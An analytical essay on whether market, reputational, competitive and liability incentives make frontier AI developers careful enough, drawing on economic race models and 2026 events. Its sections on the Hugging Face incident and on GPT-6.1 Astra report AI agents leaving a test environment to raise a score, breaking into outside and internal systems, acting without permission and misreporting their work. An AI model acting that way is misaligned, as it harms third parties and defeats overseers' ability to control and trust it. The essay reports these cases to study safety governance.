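Markets discourage product accidents because the people at risk are also the people who pay. In the simplest economic models, buyers know how dangerous a product is and subtract the harm they expect from the price they are willing to pay. If a saw causes its owner $20 of injury on average, buyers will pay $20 less for it, and the maker profits from adding any guard that removes the danger for less than $20. The legal economists Steven Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky have used such models to argue that market forces can partly or fully take the place of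 liability. Companies that sell similar products may even overspend on safety to take customers from each other.

Real buyers do not know everything about a product's safety, and Trout reports that the less they can observe, the further companies' care falls below the right level. Reputation can make up for some of what buyers do not know, but less well as competition increases. Even experts find it hard to judge how safe a frontier model is, so we should not expect customers to discipline AI companies perfectly either.

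Third parties lack this leverage over the company. The neighbours of a leaking waste site pay its owner nothing, so they can't withhold payment, and the owner's customers get the same service whether or not the site leaks. Lawsuits therefore matter much more for accidents that harm people other than customers. Research that protects outsiders is already a poor investment because rivals share the benefit, and a high upfront cost makes it a worse one. Some of the damage to reputation also falls on other companies. Trout compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island because it would damage the reputation of the whole industry, including careful companies.

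The article recommends that governments require major AI developers to carry insurance against catastrophes, and Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, that could profit from such a rule. The company did not pay for the research, which Trout says was complete before the job began. The article also relies mainly on theory and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to others. But the point about customers and third parties comes from older work in economics, and a reader can accept it without wanting compulsory insurance.

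### A company's wish to survive

A disaster could bankrupt a developer, and its owners would then lose its expected future profits as well as its current assets. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this "survival motive" can make a company more careful than society needs it to be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer owns $20 billion in cash and equipment and expects future profits worth $480 billion. If an accident with $30 billion in damages bankrupted it, the owners would lose $500 billion, far more than the harm done, and would go to great lengths to avoid such an accident. (In practice, lenders would probably rescue a company with such prospects.) An accident that did $10 trillion of harm would cost the owners the same $500 billion. Self-preservation therefore protects the public best against disasters just large enough to ruin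 the company.

The wish to survive can also make a company less careful. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a company that is more likely to go bankrupt from poor profits than from an accident spends less on care, even less than its inability to pay full damages would suggest. Trout cites studies in which companies with low operating margins, including airlines, had less safe products or more workplace injuries. An AI developer that fears losing to its rivals more than it fears a disaster is in much the same position.

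### Delays and withheld releases in 2026

Several developers held something back in 2026, and these decisions are the best recent evidence that such motives lead companies to take care. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted its development to be safe internally as well as after release.

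Zeff describes such cancellations as rare, and this one must have cost OpenAI some sales. But customers' wishes could explain much of the decision, because few people want to pay for an agent that misreports its own work. The cancellation would have been stronger evidence of care for outsiders if Astra's only fault had been that it could help with biological weapons. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

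According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Most of the people this protects will never be Moonshot's customers. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking than the model it replaced.

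Anthropic's measures were the most extensive. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

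Customers would hardly notice most of this, and people outside the company stand to gain from it. That makes it better evidence than the Astra cancellation that a company can care about third parties. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. If the company kept up the 14-day wait until AI could do nearly all office work, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of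 office work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher, comparing the situation to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only part of what the delay was for. If the weights are harder to steal in January than they would have been in November, the six weeks did some good even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. But the estimate does undermine any claim that the delay gave the rest of society much time to prepare.

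None of these decisions shows that the companies take enough care, since a company with too little at stake would still take the less burdensome precautions. Outsiders would also need to know which precautions a company considered and rejected, and companies rarely announce those. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" from all the leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions.

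### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this happened during an "evaluation of our models". The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and had set out on their own to get a higher score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They left the test environment, got into Hugging Face's computers and took some private code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems. The case resembles Trout's example of a model that escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's servers, although the harm was far from catastrophic.

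OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. It acknowledged in its technical report that it saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The New York Times reported that two employees had written to top executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of that story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the two employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. A company spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously, according to a Chinese summary of the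 Times report (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

If the Times account is right, the staff motive failed where it should be strongest. People who understood the danger told those who could act on it, but the release schedule took priority. Staff can also lose their jobs, whatever the reason. In October, OpenAI fired members of its safety team who had been involved in investigating the break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their firings, and that OpenAI responded in a memo to staff and a public statement.

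OpenAI clearly had motives for care, however the courts may judge the incident, and it changed its behaviour afterwards. Altman said that the incident had forced the company to pause model training, and that AI developers might have to slow down so society could prepare. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and repairs, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He also said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. Two months later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went beyond what users had authorised, a fault much like the one in the earlier incident. Pusateri said that the company had slowed some of its AI development and was changing its research and testing.

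One accident would not prove that a company takes too little care, because even the right amount of spending leaves some risk. The reported reason for ignoring the warnings is stronger evidence. A slower test would have delayed OpenAI, while much of the harm from a faster one fell on another company. The theory of external costs predicts too little care in such a case. But indifference to outsiders cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, which it had good reason to protect. OpenAI also seems to have misjudged the danger to itself.

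In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI made its costliest known changes only after its agents had harmed someone and the public had heard about it. A company can learn this way from a break-in because it can help repair the damage, but it can't learn this way from a pandemic.

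## Competition between developers

A frontier developer that takes a precaution its rivals skip may lose customers, investors and staff to them. Competition can therefore push a company to take less care than its managers think wise. Supporters of voluntary responsibility have to show either that competition rarely has this effect or that companies can deal with it themselves.

### A race that neither company wants

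Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers are competing for a market that will bring $100 billion in profit. Each must decide whether to spend three extra months testing its next model. If both make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one skips the tests, it releases first and earns $70 billion, and its rival earns $30 billion. But each company that skips the tests also adds to the risk of an accident that would discredit the whole industry, and that added risk lowers both companies' expected profits by $10 billion each.

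| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets $50 billion, B gets $50 billion | A gets $20 billion, B gets $60 billion |
| **A skips the tests** | A gets $60 billion, B gets $20 billion | A gets $30 billion, B gets $30 billion |

If B tests, A gets $50 billion by testing and $60 billion by skipping. If B skips, A gets $20 billion by testing and $30 billion by skipping. So whatever B does, A gets $10 billion more by skipping, and the same is true of B. Both skip, and each ends up with $30 billion when it could have had $50 billion if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

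Both companies would be better off if something forced them both to test, even though neither has misjudged the danger and the table leaves out any harm to the public. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for regulation that requires a precaution it doesn't take alone. Any penalty above $10 billion for skipping the tests would make testing the better choice in every case, whether a court, a regulator or the other company imposed it.

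Real developers compete again with each new model, which gives them some protection against the incentive to skip testing. Suppose each company tests until the other skips testing, then never tests again. A company that skips gains $10 billion once but loses $20 billion in every later round. It will keep testing if a dollar in the next round is worth at least 33 cents to it today, which is not a demanding condition.

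But this works only if each company can see whether the other has tested, and companies test in private. The companies must also expect more rounds of competition. A developer that falls behind may be unable to raise money for its next model, and one that gets far enough ahead may never have to compete with its rivals again. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If that continues, a small lead could become permanent, and the threat of punishment in later rounds would no longer deter anyone.

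### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race that has only one round. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the winner takes the prize. The race goes as follows:

1. Chance gives each team a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, q, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
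3. Each team's score is c − q, since precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability q and causes a disaster with probability 1 − q.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 1, a team can just make up for the largest possible gap in skill by dropping all its precautions.

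Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all n teams choose the same q. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth qe to the team, so it expects to gain εqe/µ. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. It would have won with probability 1/n, so this costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

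q = µ/(en)

and the chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety.

This explains why extra teams make the race more dangerous. A team with many rivals would probably have lost anyway, so it gives up little by gambling. With µ at 1, the formulas for the three states of knowledge in the model give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
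|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less hostility makes every case safer. In the top row, halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger completely.

Teams in the model are always safest when they know nothing about capability. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, since it can win only by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it chooses its safety level based on its lead over the runner-up. If it leads by 0.2 and e is 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Frontier developers publish test scores and can try each other's models on the day of release, so they know a good deal about who is close behind. This result is about knowing how capable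 rivals are, but companies that want to agree on precautions also need to know how careful their rivals are.

Extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

### What the race model assumes

The model depends heavily on the assumption that there is a single prize. In most markets second place is worth having, and a company that comes second can try again, so it has less reason to gamble. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but a test that finds faults customers would have complained about may save time overall.

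Enmity, e, matters most. If e is 0, no team cuts its safety, however many rivals it has. An e of 1 is hard to believe for human extinction, since few executives would consider a competitor's success as bad as their own death. Barnett's point that developers would die along with everybody else is therefore a good reason to expect a lower e. The point is weaker for smaller catastrophes, because an executive who expects to survive a pandemic but fears bankruptcy could easily have an e close to 1.

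Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the model shows that danger can arise even among teams that all want to avoid a disaster and would suffer from it themselves. Harm to outsiders is an additional problem, because the teams don't consider it when making their decisions. Armstrong and colleagues left agreements between teams out of the model, but they recommended building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims as ways to escape the race.

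### The most optimistic developer decides

A group of developers can also take too many risks without rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who care only about the common good, each of whom can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group, because it takes only one person who underestimates the harm.

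The more developers have a type of model whose weights are too dangerous to publish, the more likely it is that at least one will publish them, even if every developer studies the question honestly. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe, and they judge independently, the chance of publication is 10% with one developer, 41% with five, and 65% with ten.

Real developers read much of the same research, so their mistakes overlap and the chance grows more slowly. But their leaders disagree widely about the danger. Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's August 2026 statement, Zuckerberg is surprised that so many AI developers talk of doom. If each company sets its own threshold, the least worried company determines how much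 risk everyone faces.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less. A developer could likewise treat its rivals' refusal to release something as evidence that its own estimate is too optimistic. This remedy is voluntary, but it works only if the most confident company is willing to question its own judgment.

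The same mechanism can benefit the public when most developers are too timid, because one bold company can release a valuable system that the others would have held back. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this more favourable view. Vetoes can also hold back useful systems, since the most pessimistic official decides when several must all approve a release. The case for an outside check is therefore much stronger when a mistake would be irreversible. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, while a company can still release a useful system after a six-month delay.

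### Whether a safe reputation wins business

Three days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Zuckerberg replied in a post that companies did not need to coordinate. Zuckerberg (2026) argued that people won't want to use agents that don't do what they ask, so trust and alignment will decide which products succeed. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote. He added that companies face significant liability for harm. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) described the post as an apparent break with the leaders of other top companies.

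If he is right, the numbers in the payoff table change. Suppose that when only one company tests, customers notice and move some of their business to it. If this shifts more than $10 billion of profit from the careless company to the careful one, both companies will test without any law or agreement. With a shift of $15 billion, for example, a company that skips the tests alone gets $45 billion instead of $60 billion, less than the $50 billion it would get by testing. The careful company gets $35 billion instead of $20 billion, more than the $30 billion it would get by skipping the tests too.

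As evidence, Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer and more secure, without first asking its rivals to do the same. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reported in October that Meta had caught up with the leading developers, so the delay evidently didn't stop it from competing. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model also suggests that a leading company can exercise some caution and stay competitive.

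But customers have little reason to pay for the protection of strangers, so Zuckerberg's argument works only for the kind of alignment that makes an agent obey its user. An obedient agent is dangerous if its user wants help with a biological weapon. The argument also barely applies to dangerous behaviour during internal testing, before there are any customers. Meta's delay fits his theory, but a company that delays a consumer product to make it more secure may simply be improving the product.

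Zuckerberg also proposed that developers devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build ever better AI. That would make it less likely that one developer gains a permanent lead. Meta has promised to do this, but a company with billions of users has business reasons to do it anyway. A rival that expects to win by automating its own research has business reasons not to.

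### Pledges with penalties

Companies might also escape the race by making promises to each other. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues studied this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), using a model in which two developers race through many rounds. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and works faster. The first to finish wins a prize far larger than the profit from any single round, and the two share it if they finish together. A developer that skips precautions loses all its gains if a disaster happens.

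A developer that skips precautions works at speed v, compared with 1 for a careful one, and has a probability r of causing a disaster. Two careful developers together earn more than two careless ones if r is above 1 − 1/v, but developers settle on care voluntarily only if r is above 1 − 1/(3v). In the main example v is 1.5, so the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. The range between them is a dilemma zone, where developers would all do better if they took precautions but mostly don't. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies have earned the most, rather than assuming that companies calculate all this.

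The model then lets developers pledge to take precautions. A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it, and a developer that breaks it is slowed down as punishment. A developer that refuses to pledge can skip precautions without punishment, but it gains little, because developers willing to pledge also skip precautions when their rival refuses.

The results were good by the standards of the model. When the risk was low, most developers refused to pledge and worked fast. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, most pledged, kept their pledges and punished developers who broke theirs. When the risk was higher, most took care without needing a pledge. A rule that punished everybody who skipped precautions did worse at low risk, because it discouraged risk-taking that left the developers better off. Regulators could avoid this mistake only by knowing the risk in advance, which is difficult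 with a new technology.

Much of the effect of pledges comes from punishing developers that break them. In one case, the punisher gives up 0.3 units of its own speed to take a full unit from the cheat, and pledges greatly reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. When the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, some developers pledge, skip the precautions anyway and survive. When an outside institution does the punishing, weaker penalties also lead to a smaller reduction in unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues suggest that companies could punish a cheat through its public reputation, or use legal contracts to make pledges binding.

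A developer in this model is free not to promise, but it is penalized if it breaks a promise. Voluntary responsibility has no such penalty. The model therefore supports letting companies choose which commitments to make, but not relying on commitments that nobody enforces, such as those in the Joint Commitment.

The model also leaves out harm to outsiders. A disaster only wipes out the careless developer's winnings, which is why skipping precautions can count as the best outcome even with a 30% chance of disaster. If outsiders' losses counted, taking precautions would be better for society at much lower levels of risk. But at those levels, the developers in the model refuse to pledge because pledging doesn't benefit them. Agreements can correct the harm that companies do to each other, but companies have no similar reason to agree to protect everyone else.

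Someone also has to check that companies keep their pledges. Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and would report incidents. This could let rivals know how careful the others are being, which they need to know to reach an agreement. It is harder to deal with a company that refuses to take part. Forlini argued that Meta's progress had destroyed any hope of a coordinated slowdown, because such an effort fails if one party doesn't comply. This argument is too strong for agreements on precautions that take little time or money, since a company might keep to those while a rival ignores them. The argument is much more plausible when the agreement requires companies to give up months of progress.

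### Antitrust law as an obstacle

An agreement between rivals to slow down resembles a cartel, in which companies agree to produce less so they can charge more. American antitrust law forbids many such agreements, and a safety motive does not easily excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competing on price because cheap bids would lead to unsafe work.

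Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says developers could cooperate by testing each other's models, reporting incidents to each other, sharing computing power for safety work, or agreeing to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tried out tests on each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, runs a scheme for sharing safety information among its members. A joint pause would do the most to stop a race, but it looks far more like a cartel than joint testing does, because it restricts output while testing leaves each company free to release what it likes.

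Felstead thinks the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from useful cooperation, even if they have little legal reason to fear one. Federal agencies had joint guidelines that acknowledged the benefits of some collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in 2024. Felstead wants Congress to consider new protections modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing, and regulators to explain what they will allow.

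The fear proved reasonable. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement and that slower progress reduces the value of a subscription, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Whether public statements of support amount to an agreement is open to dispute.

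The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They argue, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, that companies may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. If the subscribers win, an agreement among the companies would be unlawful. A company could still act alone, though the payoff table suggests it would often lose too much by doing so, or it could wait for the government.

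Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Both may be right, since companies can do a lot of joint testing under existing law but would take a large legal risk by agreeing on a pause. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Their suspicion has some basis, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release models could also discuss how to keep out newcomers.

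The most valuable agreements between companies may need an antitrust waiver, which only the government can grant. This weakens the argument that companies can coordinate without the state. A law requiring companies to slow down avoids the problem, because they don't have to make an agreement with each other.

### Rivalry with China

A country that slows its own companies may let another country take the lead. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made this argument in August 2026, saying a new regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg's statement that month also called for the United States to compete against China, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*.

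The argument is strongest if the rival would be less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers have an 80% chance of building a very powerful system before Chinese developers do, with a 4% risk of catastrophe if they are first. A six-month slowdown would halve that risk to 2% but cut their chance of being first to 60%. If the risk is 10% when the Chinese developers are first, the total risk is 5.2% with or without the slowdown. Slowing down raises the total risk if the Chinese developers' figure is above 10% and lowers it if the figure is below 10%. Whether a slowdown helps therefore depends on how much safer it makes the system, how much it reduces the chance of being first, and how much less careful the rival is.

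A voluntary delay sets a country back as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Rivalry with China is therefore an argument against long delays, whoever decides on them, and doesn't in itself favour voluntary commitments over laws. It is also a weak argument against precautions that cause no delay. Better protection for a model's weights even helps a country keep its lead, because anyone who steals them gets the model without the years of work.

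A pause in American AI development may also slow Chinese developers, who would have less to copy to the extent that they depend on distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The American government has accused Chinese companies of doing this with American models. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg defended distillation in general and said the United States could not lead if it restricted itself.

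Chinese companies will not necessarily ignore safety. Moonshot has already accepted a lower score on a hacking test to limit misuse of its model, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. In the race model, hostility between competitors increases the danger. With µ at 1 and two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. In this model, a government that considers a Chinese lead as bad as a catastrophe makes the race more dangerous.

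Amodei thinks that the democracies can slow down together without losing their lead, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. He would then seek whatever agreement is possible with authoritarian governments, though he acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify. A country that kept such an agreement while another secretly broke it would be in the same position as the developer that tested alone.

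## Liability law as the safeguard that remains

If governments add no new rules for frontier AI, people it injures can still sue. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even when the victims are not its customers. Supporters of voluntary responsibility, including Zuckerberg, therefore rely partly on lawsuits to make companies careful where concern for reputation and customers does not.

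### What the victims would have to prove

Most victims would sue for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. They would have to prove four things:

1. **Duty.** The developer owed them a duty of care. American law imposes this duty towards everyone a company foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain.
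2. **Breach.** The developer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
3. **Causation.** The lack of care led to the injury, through a chain of events that the court accepts.
4. **Damages.** The victims suffered a loss that the law recognises, usually physical injury or damage to property.

One of the hypothetical cases that van der Merwe and colleagues described in 2024 looks a lot like the Hugging Face incident two years later. In it, researchers ask a model they are testing to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the test environment and damages millions of machines. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could plausibly hold the company liable under existing law.

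A developer's liability would depend largely on what counts as reasonable care. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but following common practice is not always enough. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer could be negligent even if its rivals omitted the same precautions.

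The voluntary promises in a company's safety framework can be used as evidence against it. Suppose a developer promises to block requests about dangerous viruses, switches the filter off to save money, and someone then uses the model to make such a virus. The victims' lawyers would cite the promise to the jury as proof that the company knew of the danger and considered the precaution reasonable. In California, they could also argue that SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, and courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise the company to promise less and to use vaguer words.

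Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and to keeping wild animals, such as tigers. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, they consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Frontier AI development might qualify, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous and seldom apply the rule to a maker that no longer controls its product. Product liability law is also partly strict, but most courts that have considered the question do not treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one.

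The choice between the two rules matters because courts ask only narrow questions in negligence cases. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares a developer to a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Likewise, a court wouldn't ask whether a developer should have released its model at all, so a developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability for a disaster, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

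### The case for relying on the courts

Defenders of this arrangement can reasonably argue that negligence law already covers technologies no legislator has thought of. A regulator has to guess in advance which precautions will matter, whereas a court can look at what went wrong. The developer can use its own knowledge to find the cheapest way to prevent harm. Companies may also find it harder to influence judges and juries in fifty states than a single agency in Washington. In the model of care, a company that always paid in full for the harm it caused would choose the level of care that society wants.

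Anthropic once made a version of this argument in a letter about SB 1047, an earlier California bill. Weil reports that the company asked legislators to focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Weil agrees that developers know better than regulators which precautions to take, but thinks present law is far too weak to make them use that knowledge. Van der Merwe and colleagues also see advantages in lawsuits, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

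### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

A court can order a company to pay $10 trillion, but the victims will receive no more than the company has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages a court could award. Let A be the company's assets, H the harm and p the probability of a catastrophe. Even if courts always found the company liable, its expected liability would be only

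p × min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. For the imaginary company worth $500 billion, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, this gives:

| Harm done by the catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Company's expected liability | Share the company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | 100% |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | $5 billion | 25% |
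| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion | 5% |

Liability works as its defenders hope for harms up to $500 billion. Beyond that, the amount the company expects to pay stops growing, so it has no financial reason to make a very large disaster smaller. If a disaster had a 1% chance of happening, a precaution that reduced the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth $90 billion to society but nothing to the company, which would lose $500 billion either way.

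Full liability changes nothing for a company that the disaster would ruin anyway. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and after a catastrophe its customers would leave and its shares would become worthless even if nobody sued. Its owners already stand to lose $500 billion. A law that made the company liable for another $10 trillion would not increase their loss, because their shares would already be worthless. The law would make a difference only if the company could otherwise have survived, perhaps because its customers were unharmed and stayed.

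A negligence rule solves part of this problem. Suppose a measure costs $4 billion and halves the 1% chance of catastrophe. Under strict liability, the company pays after a catastrophe whether or not it adopted the measure, so adopting it saves only $2.5 billion of the company's $5 billion expected liability, and the company declines. Under negligence, a company that adopts the measure has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so spending $4 billion saves it $5 billion. But the company must predict what a court will consider reasonable, which is hard when courts have decided so few cases about frontier AI. It would also still refuse a measure that cost $10 billion, because that is more than its expected liability.

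Frontier developers have a lot of money, but the worst disasters cost far more. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina's damage and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Anthropic's money would just about cover the hurricane, but less than 1% of the pandemic. The company could try to raise more by selling shares, but investors would pay little for them just after such a disaster. It has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so in a bankruptcy its suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever was left.

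Evidence that companies behave this way comes from oil and gas. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied producers in Texas, where a small company could pollute, go bankrupt and leave the clean-up to others. Texas then began requiring producers to post bonds, a form of insurance under which an outside firm pays if the producer does not. Small producers did much less environmental damage afterwards. They also produced less, but larger companies with better environmental records took over most of that production. The production that disappeared altogether was high-cost and did society more harm than good.

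The Texas producers were already liable for their pollution. The bonds only made that liability harder to escape through bankruptcy, so the study is good evidence that bankruptcy had been weakening the incentive to take care. Frontier developers are vastly larger than these producers, but the incentive depends on a company's assets relative to the harm it could do. The more important difference is that insurers could price the risks of an oil well from long experience, which they lack with frontier AI.

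### Harm that is hard to bring to court

Proving causation may be difficult even when the developer could afford to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it. After a pandemic caused by an attack, investigators might have to work out how much a chatbot's answers had added to the attacker's own training and to what was already on the internet.

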